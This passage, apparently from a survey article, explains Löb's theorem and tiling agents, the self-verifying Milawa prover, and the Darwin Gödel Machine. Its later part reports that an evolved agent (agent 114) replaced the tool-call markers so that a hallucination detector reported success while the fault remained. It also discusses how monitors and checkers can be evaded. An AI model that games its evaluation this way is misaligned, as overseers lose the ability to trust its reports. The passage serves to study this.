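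An agent that starts with Tₙ has *n* replacements before its line reaches plain arithmetic. With *n* = 1,000 and one replacement a day, it gets there in less than three years. Starting with a system that combines all the Tₙ doesn't prevent this, since the first successor has to use one particular Tₙ and the countdown begins from that *n*. Mathematicians can extend the list with infinite ordinals, numbers that continue the counting order beyond all the finite ones. But any decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such line of successors ends.

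Some theorems also become unprovable with each step down. One example involves Goodstein sequences, which are sequences of whole numbers that may grow enormously before they fall to zero. Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches zero for each particular starting number, but not for all starting numbers at once. T₁ can prove the general statement. An agent using T₁ might adopt a plan that depends on it, and a successor using T₀ couldn't justify that plan.

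### Keeping the strength of the logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each provably justifies the next and none falls below a given strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor".

One approach starts from an infinite list of systems S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each with an axiom stating that the next system's theorems are true. This simple version is inconsistent. S₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in S₁ by raising every index by one. Since S₀ already takes S₁'s theorems to be true, it can then prove that its own theorems are true, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore add a condition to the axiom, so that Sₙ takes Sₙ₊₁'s theorems to be true only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard axiom system for set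 theory. A calculation confirms the condition for any particular *n*, so each agent can approve the next. But S₀ can't prove the condition for all *n*, so it can't shift its proofs up the list.

The drawback is that S₀ proves ZF inconsistent. It can derive a contradiction from the assumption that the condition holds for every *n*, so it concludes that the condition fails for some *n*, which means that ZF is inconsistent. An agent reasoning in S₀ would therefore predict that a computer searching for a contradiction in ZF will eventually find one. Hardly any mathematician expects that, and a gate that accepts false predictions about computers is poorly suited to approving software.

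The other construction uses a single system with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number. A new axiom states that if κ is greater than zero and the system proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. If the successor proves a plan safe for κ steps, the incumbent may conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Induction shows that the system is consistent with κ as large as one likes, because the new axiom has no content at κ = 0, and if one value works, so does the next. All the agents then use the same logic, but none of them proves a plan safe for an unlimited number of steps. Even the limited conclusion depends on κ being positive, which the system can't prove. It is also unclear what κ would correspond to in a working agent.

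Weaver tries to replace truth with a weaker predicate, "is assertible", meaning that someone has a perfect rational justification for the statement. His axioms let one infer from A that A is assertible, but they omit the reverse inference, which would lead to contradiction. He also gives up the law that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. To replace the missing inference, he adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". This settles the cases of the assistant, the astronomically long proof, the disjunction and the step from "each" to "all".

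That protection depends on the base system being sound. Weaver's example is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The axiom is false, but Gödel's theorem implies that the combined system is consistent. When this system is extended by Weaver's method, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every statement then becomes assertible, and the new rule would permit any action. As with the Gödel machine, consistency alone does not make the guarantee true of the world.

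Weaver points out that delegating actions is harder than using an assistant, because the incumbent has to endorse in advance every judgement the successor might make. His solution again uses unspecified numbers, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each greater than the next. The first agent acts when it can prove that "the goal is achieved" is assertible κ₁ times over (it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on). The second has to reach κ₂ levels, which is one fewer. Relying on the second agent's proof adds one level, bringing the total to κ₁, so the first agent may activate the second. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever like this, but any finite part of the list is consistent, so the whole list is too. Weaver considers an ordinary solution unlikely as the problem stands.

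### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

Ahrenbach works with logics of knowledge and belief, in which □ stands for "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". In this setting fact (c) becomes positive introspection, which says that if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. The standard logics of knowledge and belief have this property, so adding self-referential sentences to them yields Löb's theorem, which contradicts their other axioms. Ahrenbach removes positive introspection for belief. In his main replacement, beliefs must be consistent, knowledge must be true, and an agent may believe φ only if it considers it possible that it knows φ. He then constructs a small model in which Löb's theorem fails.

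An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T doesn't have this option. For such an agent, fact (c) holds because a proof is a finite object that T can verify, so designers can't remove the fact without also giving up the arithmetic.

The remedy also seems incomplete on its own terms. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and he wants agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Take a sentence K that is equivalent to "the agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, K would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know K. This is equivalent to K, so K is a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published a version of this argument in 1963, and it does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's models show that his axioms are consistent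 without such sentences, and he does not extend the logic to successors.

### Agents that reason by expected utility

An agent that requires certainty has to prove that every conclusion of its successor is true, while an agent that weighs probabilities might accept a successor with a high expected value. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues try to turn this observation into positive theorems, but they describe their results as mathematical sketches.

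Their agents follow updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should take the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. A policy is a table that gives an action for each possible observation. A self-modifying action determines some entries of the table, and every such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing.

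If the agent chooses the whole table at once and payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, it follows almost immediately that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any policy that includes a self-modification has an equivalent with the forced entries in the table from the start, and the two policies are worth exactly the same. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust.

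Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses one entry at a time and does not know what it will choose later. Suppose a self-modification now would force action *b* later.

1. The modification is worth as much as performing its harmless twin now and then doing *b* later anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a non-modifying action now and any action later.
3. The best combination is worth no more than the best non-modifying action now, followed by "whatever the joint calculation selects", even though the agent doesn't know which action that is.
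4. The joint calculation selects the same later action that the agent will choose when the time comes, and the agent knows the rule by which it chooses. The value is therefore that of the best non-modifying action now, and the modification can't be better.

The second step follows from the definition of a maximum, but the other three rest on assumptions. The fourth requires that the agent's separate decisions fit together. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If the agent thinks the probability that its other choice is green is below one third, pressing red has the higher expected value, and the agent can end up with two reds. It would then gain from a modification that made it always press green.

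Demski and colleagues consider the assumption behind the third step, which they call Faith in Joint Argmax, rather strong. It requires the agent to know how valuable its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. This comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. The follow-up *Tiling Without Omniscience* loosens the assumption by allowing an error of size ε in this estimate. The result is then that no modification looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. An agent that always takes the best-looking option could still adopt a modification that looks better by less than ε, so the error has to shrink towards zero uniformly across all modifications as the agent learns.

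The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single entry and do not set off further modifications. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this restriction, but not completely, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change and so can't learn from experience whether it was good. The theorem also shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer any modification, so the agent could still adopt one when two options tie.

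More fundamentally, these theorems give conditions under which an agent does not modify itself, whereas a Gödel machine is designed to find reasons to rewrite itself, most of which involve saving time. The agents in the theorems calculate expected values without using time or computing power, and their payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, so making a subroutine twice as fast gains them nothing unless it changes what they do. Demski and colleagues regard limited computing power as the main open problem and have only conjectures about how to treat it.

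### Whether the obstacle applies to the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's claim that one proof covers every later rewrite, so that all meta-levels collapse into one, rests on his optimality theorem, which describes the machine from outside and assumes that its axioms are consistent. The machine doesn't have to prove that assumption before rewriting itself; it only has to prove the target theorem. Löb's theorem is therefore compatible with Schmidhuber's, but it limits which target theorems the machine can prove when a rewrite's value depends on what a later proof searcher will accept. To show that a new searcher will make good decisions, the machine would have to show that the target theorems this searcher proves are true. If the new searcher uses the same axioms, Löb's theorem generally prevents the machine from proving this.

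The difficulty arises even for a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The proof that justifies this rewrite relies on the premise that finding later rewrites sooner does no harm. If the axioms were inconsistent, the searcher could eventually prove a false target theorem and switch to a bad program, and a faster searcher would do so earlier. The machine can't rule this out by proving its own axioms consistent. Its designers could add the premise themselves, but the machine would then rely on their judgement of its logic.

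If the machine has a finite life, it could in principle examine every proof that the new searcher might reach before the end and check that none leads to a bad switch. But this requires predicting the successor's decisions, which would normally take longer than the machine's life. A time limit also does not simply make Löb's theorem irrelevant, because Andrew Critch has proved a version of it, mentioned by Ahrenbach, for proofs of limited length. Steunebrink's remark that Löb's theorem was a possible obstacle for his implementation seems right, since how serious it is depends on how many useful rewrites change the searcher.

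### A fixed checker

The 2013 paper starts from the demand that each modification come with a proof of its safety. Sceptics have asked why this demand isn't enough, since the system can do without the safe modifications that lack proofs. The demand causes difficulty even for the most ordinary candidate, an agent that works exactly like the current one, and not only in occasional undecidable cases.

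The more promising reply is to keep the checker fixed. In the example of the spending cap, the gate required a proof that the candidate contained an exact copy of the gate and could not alter it. A machine can establish this by comparing files, and it never has to prove that whatever the gate accepts is true. Instead, people outside the system judge that T is sound and conclude by induction that every version is safe. Weaver similarly proposes restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, so that the rewritten part can think and prove but not act on its own authority.

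A fixed checker avoids the obstacle by changing the rule for adoption. The original agent could do only what it had proved would achieve its goal, and it still can't justify the successor by that standard. It now adopts the successor because the successor passes a test of form, and the designers supply the reason for thinking that test is sufficient. This seems a good exchange for safety, since someone has to judge the first system from outside anyway.

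Those who consider the obstacle important answer that a system improving itself without limit would have reason to change its checker too, and that ordinary judgement is not reliable enough for a billion modifications, because even a tiny chance of error in each adds up. Others prefer to assume a fixed top level and study how capable the system beneath it can become, or point out that every learning program constantly modifies itself without anyone asking for such proofs. Demski and colleagues, who think the subject important, write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they give significant practical advice.

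The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a checker can be replaced. An incumbent can prove that everything a new checker accepts also has a proof in T. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the claim concerns what two programs accept and not whether the theorems of T are true. Milawa, a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker, avoids the obstacle by proving only this claim.

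## Milawa, a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker

Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that helps people find formal proofs and checks them. While running, it can replace its own proof checker with a more powerful one once the current checker has accepted a proof about the new one. Jared Davis wrote Milawa for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and replaced its checker ten times this way. Milawa is much narrower than a Gödel machine, but it works, and anyone can download the proofs and recheck them.

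*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) addresses the risk that a powerful prover will accept a false statement. Such provers use elaborate shortcuts to save their users work, and the code for these shortcuts, which looks nothing like the simple rules of a logic, can contain mistakes. Davis lists reasoning errors that developers fixed between 1998 and 2009 in seventeen releases of ACL2, the established prover on which he modelled Milawa. A checker that accepts only elementary steps is much easier to get right, but the proofs it needs are enormous. Using a powerful prover to verify itself would not show that it is reliable, and Davis compares this to asking someone whether they ever lie. He therefore started with a simple checker and used it to verify more powerful ones.

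### The first checker and the switch command

Milawa is built around a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp, which checks proofs but never searches for them. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes the kernel in detail. Its first 800 lines are the original checker, called Level 1. Level 1 treats a proof as a tree of steps, each of which names a formula and the rule that justifies it, and checks that every step obeys its rule. The rest of the kernel reads commands, which let a user submit a theorem with its proof, define a function, or switch to a new checker.

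Before the kernel carries out a switch, the user must have defined the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic and must have proved a theorem about it called the fidelity claim:

*For every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then there is some p that Level 1 accepts as a proof of the same formula.*

After the switch, the new checker verifies every later proof, including the proof of the fidelity claim for its own replacement. One lenient checker could therefore accept any number of bad successors. The fidelity claim guards against this by always comparing a candidate with Level 1, whichever checker is in use. Small changes in what counts as proved can't add up over many rounds, as changes in the goal could in a Gödel machine that replaces its utility function and then uses the replacement to evaluate the next candidate.

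No command can change the part of the kernel that looks for the fidelity claim. The kernel must also ensure that the checker it runs is the one the claim describes. That claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a Lisp program. If the two could differ, a user might prove the claim for a strict function and then run a lax program under the same name. The kernel prevents this by creating both from a single definition and refusing to redefine its own functions.

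Milawa requires a proof that a new checker is safe, but not that it is useful. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejects every proof would be safe to install, though useless. A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is worth making, but in Milawa the user decides whether a new checker is worth installing.

### From Level 1 to Level 2

The second checker, Level 2, accepts everything that Level 1 accepts and 26 further kinds of step. One of them goes directly from "A or B" to "B or A". Level 1 has no such rule, but it reaches the same result in two extra lines:

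1. A ∨ B (already proved)
2. ¬A ∨ A (an instance of a basic rule)
3. B ∨ A (from lines 1 and 2 by the cut rule, which takes X ∨ Y and ¬X ∨ Z to Y ∨ Z)

Davis wrote a small function, called a builder, that turns any Level 1 proof of "A or B" into a Level 1 proof of "B or A" by adding these lines. He then proved that its output is always a well-formed proof, that it has the right conclusion and that Level 1 accepts it. So if Level 2 accepts this step and the starting formula has a Level 1 proof, the new formula has one too. Once each of the 26 rules has such a theorem, induction over the steps of a proof gives the fidelity claim for Level 2 as a whole. When Level 2 checks this step, it only confirms that the step has the right shape. It never runs the builder, but the theorem guarantees that the builder could have supplied the missing lines.

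Davis first sketched the argument in ACL2 and then repeated it in Milawa's own full prover. The result did not depend on either program being correct, since both were used only to find proofs. The full prover wrote out the proof in elementary steps, which Level 1 checked. The fidelity proof for Level 2, including the supporting libraries, contained 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes on disk. Davis had seriously doubted that a proof of this kind could be made small enough to check.

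Once the claim is recorded, the command to switch to Level 2 changes one entry in the kernel's memory. This makes proofs shorter, and one of the new steps replaces 126 elementary ones.

### Ten replacements

Davis then used Level 2 to check the fidelity proof for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. He chose the rules for each level by measuring which operations added most to the size of his proofs, and left out any that the current checker could not yet verify with a proof of manageable size. A single step of a Level 11 proof can apply a series of the prover's most powerful methods.

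The table gives the size of the proofs that Davis checked to install each level. The last two columns give the results when he wrote out a proof of one further theorem, about a routine that evaluates expressions, for each checker. Sizes are in billions of conses, the two-part cells from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | Main addition | Proofs checked to install it | Size of the sample proof | Minutes to check the sample |
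|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary rules | – | Ran out of memory after 25 | – |
| 2 | Propositional rules | 18.5 | 8.3 | 524 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 8.0 | 4.3 | 89 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 19.1 | 1.1 | 47 |
| 5 | Records of equivalences | 9.3 | 1.0 | 52 |
| 6 | Splitting a goal into cases | 3.3 | 0.43 | 46 |
| 7 | Full case-splitting method | 0.9 | 0.22 | 31 |
| 8 | Records of rewriting steps | 6.8 | 0.17 | 24 |
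| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 1.5 | 0.13 | 7 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 60.6 | 0.06 | 8 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 2.7 | 0.03 | 3 |

Altogether the ten replacements needed 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, which take up 8.4 gigabytes. Davis checked them on several computers with different Lisp systems, in case one of the machines made an error. The fastest complete run took 19 hours, on a laptop, and the slowest took 13 days. Some of the Lisp systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

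The sample theorem has a Level 1 proof (first row of the table), but it didn't fit in the 32 gigabytes of memory on Davis's machine. Moore, Davis's supervisor, explains in *Milawa*, an abstract for a talk on the work, that the prover is faithful to the trusted checker "resource constraints aside", meaning that a Level 1 proof of each result exists but nobody has to produce it. A user of Level 11 may therefore rely on theorems whose Level 1 proofs no computer will ever write out.

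### Why Löb's theorem does not stand in the way

In the notation of the previous section, let □₁φ mean that Level 1 accepts some proof of φ, and let □₂φ mean the same for Level 2. The fidelity claim is

□₂φ → □₁φ

while the statement that Löb's theorem puts out of reach is

□₁φ → φ

for every φ. Davis could prove the fidelity claim with his builders, which turn the proofs that Level 2 accepts into proofs that Level 1 accepts, without ever asking whether those proofs lead to true conclusions.

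This also satisfies the Vingean principle, since Level 1 approves Level 2 without any information about which theorems Level 2 will later check. All eleven levels prove exactly the same theorems, ignoring limits of time and memory, so the logic doesn't get weaker from level to level the way it does when each agent can trust only a successor with fewer axioms. The series could therefore continue indefinitely, but the logic can't get stronger either. A checker that used a new axiom to prove something Level 1 can't prove would fail the requirement, even if the axiom was sound.

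People still have to make the step from "this has a proof" to "this is true". The ACL2 website describes the reasoning as a chain in which people trust checker A, use A to prove that B is trustworthy, and so can trust B. This requires them to believe that whatever Level 1 proves is true. The kernel only follows its program, which adds a formula to the list of theorems once the current checker has accepted a proof of it. If Level 1's axioms were inconsistent, Level 1 would accept a fidelity claim for any checker, including an unsound one.

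Davis gave an ordinary mathematical argument that the rules of Level 1 are sound. Davis and Myreen later proved this by machine in HOL4, a prover for higher-order logic. They could do so because higher-order logic is stronger than Milawa's logic. Proving higher-order logic consistent takes a still stronger system, and when John Harrison did it for the prover HOL Light, he had to add an axiom. Tiling agents face the same steps down in strength, but here people take them once, outside the system, and Milawa can replace its proof checker without taking any more.

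### An attempt to extend the method to agents

Before an agent hands over control, it must establish that its successor's actions will achieve the goal. Milawa's proof that the successor's theorems are also theorems of the incumbent leaves one more step to reach that conclusion. Benja Fallenstein, then at MIRI, and Ramana Kumar worked on this step in HOL4 in 2015. Kumar had relevant experience, since his dissertation, Kumar (2016), presents a verified compiler and a verified theorem-prover kernel for higher-order logic that is designed to run on it.

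Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the inference from "φ is provable in higher-order logic" to φ itself. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove there is one. This let them construct, inside HOL4, a model in which all the theorems of ordinary higher-order logic are true, and then transfer statements from the model to HOL4 itself. The added assumption makes the outer system stronger than the one it trusts, as Löb's theorem requires. An agent that reasoned this way could approve a successor that lacked the assumption, but not one that shared it. They therefore used an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to extend the method to a technique intended for systems that replace themselves.

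The work developed only the logical tools, without an agent that used them to choose an action or approve a successor. The tools also required axioms much stronger than any Milawa needs.

### Down to the machine code

Even with a sound logic and a correct kernel, Milawa still depends on the software that runs the kernel. Ordinary Lisp systems contain many megabytes of unverified source code. Davis and Myreen replaced them with Jitawa, a small Lisp system of about 8,200 machine instructions, and proved in HOL4 that it runs Lisp programs correctly. Jitawa needed a compiler because each new proof checker is supplied as a definition and must run fast enough to process gigabytes of proofs.

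Their final theorem covers the logic, the kernel and Jitawa together. Whatever commands a user gives, including any series of switches, the system either stops with an error message or prints only formulas that are true according to the formal definition of Milawa's logic. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran all ten replacements on Jitawa to show that the system does more than that. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a fast unverified Lisp system.

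The proof also revealed two small bugs in the kernel. One was a harmless omission from a table. The other allowed the kernel to accept certain malformed definitions as axioms. Davis and Myreen don't see how anyone could have used either to prove something false. But both bugs had been printed in the dissertation, and many careful people had read the kernel's code without noticing them. That is a reason for caution about any gate whose safety depends on a first checker being short enough to read.

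Davis and Myreen list what a determined sceptic could still doubt. An error in HOL4, or in the software or hardware it ran on, may have let a faulty proof through. Their description of the processor may be wrong, or a real processor may not behave as its designers intended. The operating system may fail to deliver input and output correctly or to keep other programs out of Milawa's memory. A definition, such as the definition of truth for formulas, may not express what they meant. A sceptic might worry more about the definitions than the hardware, because running the proofs again on another machine would not reveal a wrong definition.

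### What such proofs cost

Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. Davis and Myreen expect the same work on a mainstream prover to be considerably harder, because they kept Milawa's logic and programming language simple to make verification easier.

Much of the effort went into making proofs small enough to handle. When Davis tried to verify the case-splitting routine for Level 6, one attempt produced a proof of 78 billion conses. He reduced it to 0.76 billion by hiding a repeated case distinction inside a separate function. The largest proof in the project, for the fast rewriting routine in Level 10, fell from 241 billion conses to under 20 billion.

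An AI system that is good at formal proof could do much of this work without having to be trustworthy, because its proofs would go through the same checker as the unverified Milawa prover's did. Such help is nearly essential for a system that modifies itself often, since experts can't spend months working on each candidate.

Even if proofs took less effort to produce, the computer would still have to check them, which took Milawa between two and twelve hours per replacement on average, going by the 19-hour and five-day runs. People would also still have to write and read the fidelity claim, the definition of the logic and the description of the processor. A faster prover would have prevented the two bugs in the verified zlib library only if someone had thought to extend the proofs to the places where the bugs were. An automated prover might also be more likely than a human user to exploit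 flaws in the checker. A person who finds a way to get a malformed definition accepted will probably report it, but a system rewarded for getting candidates accepted may use it.

Milawa's requirement is also unusually easy to state. Level 1 defines exactly which formulas count as theorems, and a proof depends on nothing outside the computer, so the fidelity claim can cover every possible input without any assumption about the environment. It would be harder to state the requirement that a new version of a coding agent solve its users' problems at least as well as the old one, because nothing like Level 1 defines a solved problem. Someone would have to write that definition in the logic and supply axioms about which problems users will bring, and the proof would be no more reliable than those axioms.

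## The Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests changes instead of proving them

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with programs that mark the answers, so it does not need a definition of a solved task in logic. Zhang, Hu and colleagues described the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (May 2025), which the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026. They keep Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but drop the proof, which they think is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, a tool for running tests may help an agent built on one language model and confuse an agent built on another. Nobody has axioms that settle which will happen, so the system tries the tool and measures the score.

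### One round of the search

Each agent consists of Python code around a language model with frozen weights. The model's output determines each action, and the code supplies the model's instructions, tools and workflow. The first agent has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files or replacing their entire contents. The system keeps every working agent in an archive, rather than keeping a single current agent, and any agent in the archive may produce the next candidate.

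1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed benchmark task. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the candidate.
4. The candidate attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
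5. If the candidate runs and can still edit a codebase, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

For the first step, an agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and already has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has none gets 0.27, so the system picks it more often. Even an agent at 20 percent with no children keeps a weight of about 0.05.

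The Darwin Gödel Machine tests candidates in stages because running one agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench costs about $350. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and uses hidden tests to check whether the agent has fixed them. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had filtered to remove unsolvable tasks. Every candidate attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. A candidate that solves over 40 percent of these 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, a candidate has to solve over 40 percent of the first 10 tasks to go on to a set of 50.

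### What it takes to enter the archive

A candidate can enter the archive without beating its parent or reaching any particular score. The 40 percent thresholds only determine how thoroughly the system tests an agent. Scores affect how often each agent becomes a parent and which one the experimenters pick as the best at the end.

The gate therefore guarantees only that a new member runs and can edit files. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3 percent of the generated agents met this condition, so nearly half of the changes broke the agent. The best measured score in the archive can never fall, because old agents stay in the archive, but the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

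Such a weak check is workable because a bad candidate costs only the money spent on testing it. The parent agent remains unchanged, whereas a Gödel machine that rewrites itself replaces its old version. This advantage depends on keeping the agents in a test environment. If an agent working on a company's servers deletes a database, restoring its parent doesn't bring the data back.

The lenient rule also preserved the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent. Two agents in that line, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule requiring each agent to outscore its parent would have ended the line at iteration 4.

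No agent can edit the archive or the rule for selecting parents, because both lie outside the code that defines an agent. Zhang and colleagues say they kept both fixed because of the cost of computing, and they leave an editable search process to future work. They also rely on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks gets better at changing itself, since changing itself is a coding task.

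### The results of 2025

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks used in the search, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the rate rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent, a gain of 24 points. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and the best agent on the whole of Polyglot, most of which the search had never used, and found a smaller gain of 16.5 points, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. They did not repeat this check on the whole of SWE-bench Verified, so the 50.0 percent may also be too high, because it was measured on tasks that had guided the search.

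The best agents had acquired fairly ordinary improvements. They could view selected lines of a file and replace part of its text without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account in later ones, and used a model to choose the best. For comparison, the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025 solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 tasks.

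Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset | Generated SWE-bench agents that could edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

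The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one poor change damaged everything built on top of it, and the Polyglot score didn't rise at all. The second row is more informative about self-improvement, because the agents there never used their own improvements to make further changes. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points, so most of the gain came from searching and testing, and at most the remaining 11 points came from agents getting better at changing themselves. Those 11 points are also uncertain. The full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while each of the two main comparison runs cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that result was not due to chance.

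Some of the improvements carried over to other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the replacement model, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 percent. With o3-mini, they solved 23.0 and 33.0 percent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, about twice as much as the first agent. Transfer from the Polyglot run was much weaker. Its best agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 percent, and with two other models it gained little more than one point on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise, but that seems true mainly of the SWE-bench agent.

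### When the benchmark is wrong

OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

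The auditors chose problems that models had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the audit implies that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16 percent, have faulty tests, even though people had already checked the set. A flawed test makes a good candidate look worse than it is. It can also favour a candidate that happens to produce the solution the test expects, perhaps because its model remembers the published fix. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models had trained on SWE-bench, and included Polyglot partly because it was less likely to appear in training data. Some unknown part of their best agent's measured gain may reflect faults in the tests. The audit doesn't rule out a real improvement, though, since the first and best agents faced the same tests and the SWE-bench agent also improved on Polyglot.

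When o1 proposed an improvement, its input included the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, though the coding agent did not see them while solving it. Writing solutions to particular tasks into the agent's code would have been an easy way to raise the score. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. The transfer results support their finding, but a gate has to rely on such inspections when the model proposing changes can see the test material.

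### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, the system raised its score by disabling the means of measuring it. The experiment began with a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. One log lists six tests as passed, though none of them ran. Sakana AI, which took part in the work, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these false logs stayed in the model's input, so the agent later proceeded as if its changes had passed.

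Zhang and colleagues asked whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could remove this fault. They kept the setup of the main SWE-bench experiment but scored each agent on avoiding invented tool use. An agent earned one point on a task if its log contained none, and then a second point if it used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three tasks, out of a maximum of 2.0. They considered three tasks enough because an agent that invented tool use in one was likely to do so in others.

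To detect made-up tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever it really called a tool. A model that imitated a tool call would usually imitate the markers too, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had made up the call. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification and told the agents not to change the markers.

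The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 reached 1.67, or five of the six available points, without objective hacking. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's text when no real call had taken place. Agent 114 reached the perfect 2.0 after two changes to its lineage. In the second, its parent replaced the markers with a different record format. The detector then found no markers in the model's text and reported no invented tool use, although the fault remained.

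The code looks like ordinary tidying, and a comment in it describes the change as a move to a structured format. The experiment doesn't show whether the model intended to defeat the detector, but a search that tries many changes and rewards high scores will reward an accidental workaround as readily as a deliberate one.

The candidate could not edit the checking functions, so comparing them with a stored copy would have shown no change. They failed because they relied on evidence that the candidate's own code produced. A safer design would record tool calls outside the agent, in the environment that executes them. Zhang and colleagues also found that objective hacking was more common when agents could see the checking functions, though they give no rates. Agent 114 got around the functions even though they were hidden.

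### What the safeguards support

All agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments with limited network access. This is evidence that a faulty agent could do little damage during the experiments, but not of how it would behave with real access. Zhang and colleagues did not use the evolved agents in real software development. Each execution also had a strict time limit, which prevents a runaway program from using unlimited resources. The limit protects mainly against waste, because a program can still do harm before it runs out of time.

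The archive records which agent each candidate came from and what changed. Sakana AI explains that this record made it possible to discover how agent 114 had earned its score. But the system had already accepted the agent by then, and the record helps only if someone reads it. People can review 80 or 150 changes, but Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification may produce code too complex for people to understand.

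Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour and describe the changes as "primarily" focused on coding ability. Sakana AI's summary uses "solely" instead, which is too strong given what happened in the tool-use experiment. The evidence for the weaker claim comes from monitoring and review, since the coding benchmarks do not measure safety. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a loop guided by such benchmarks could make a system less safe over many generations. They are confident that their own experiments were never unsafe, but they think larger versions could be. Among other things, they suggest including a part that the system cannot modify and that could evaluate the rest and stop it. This is similar to the fixed gate that avoids the Löbian obstacle.

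### Systems that edit their own improvement procedure

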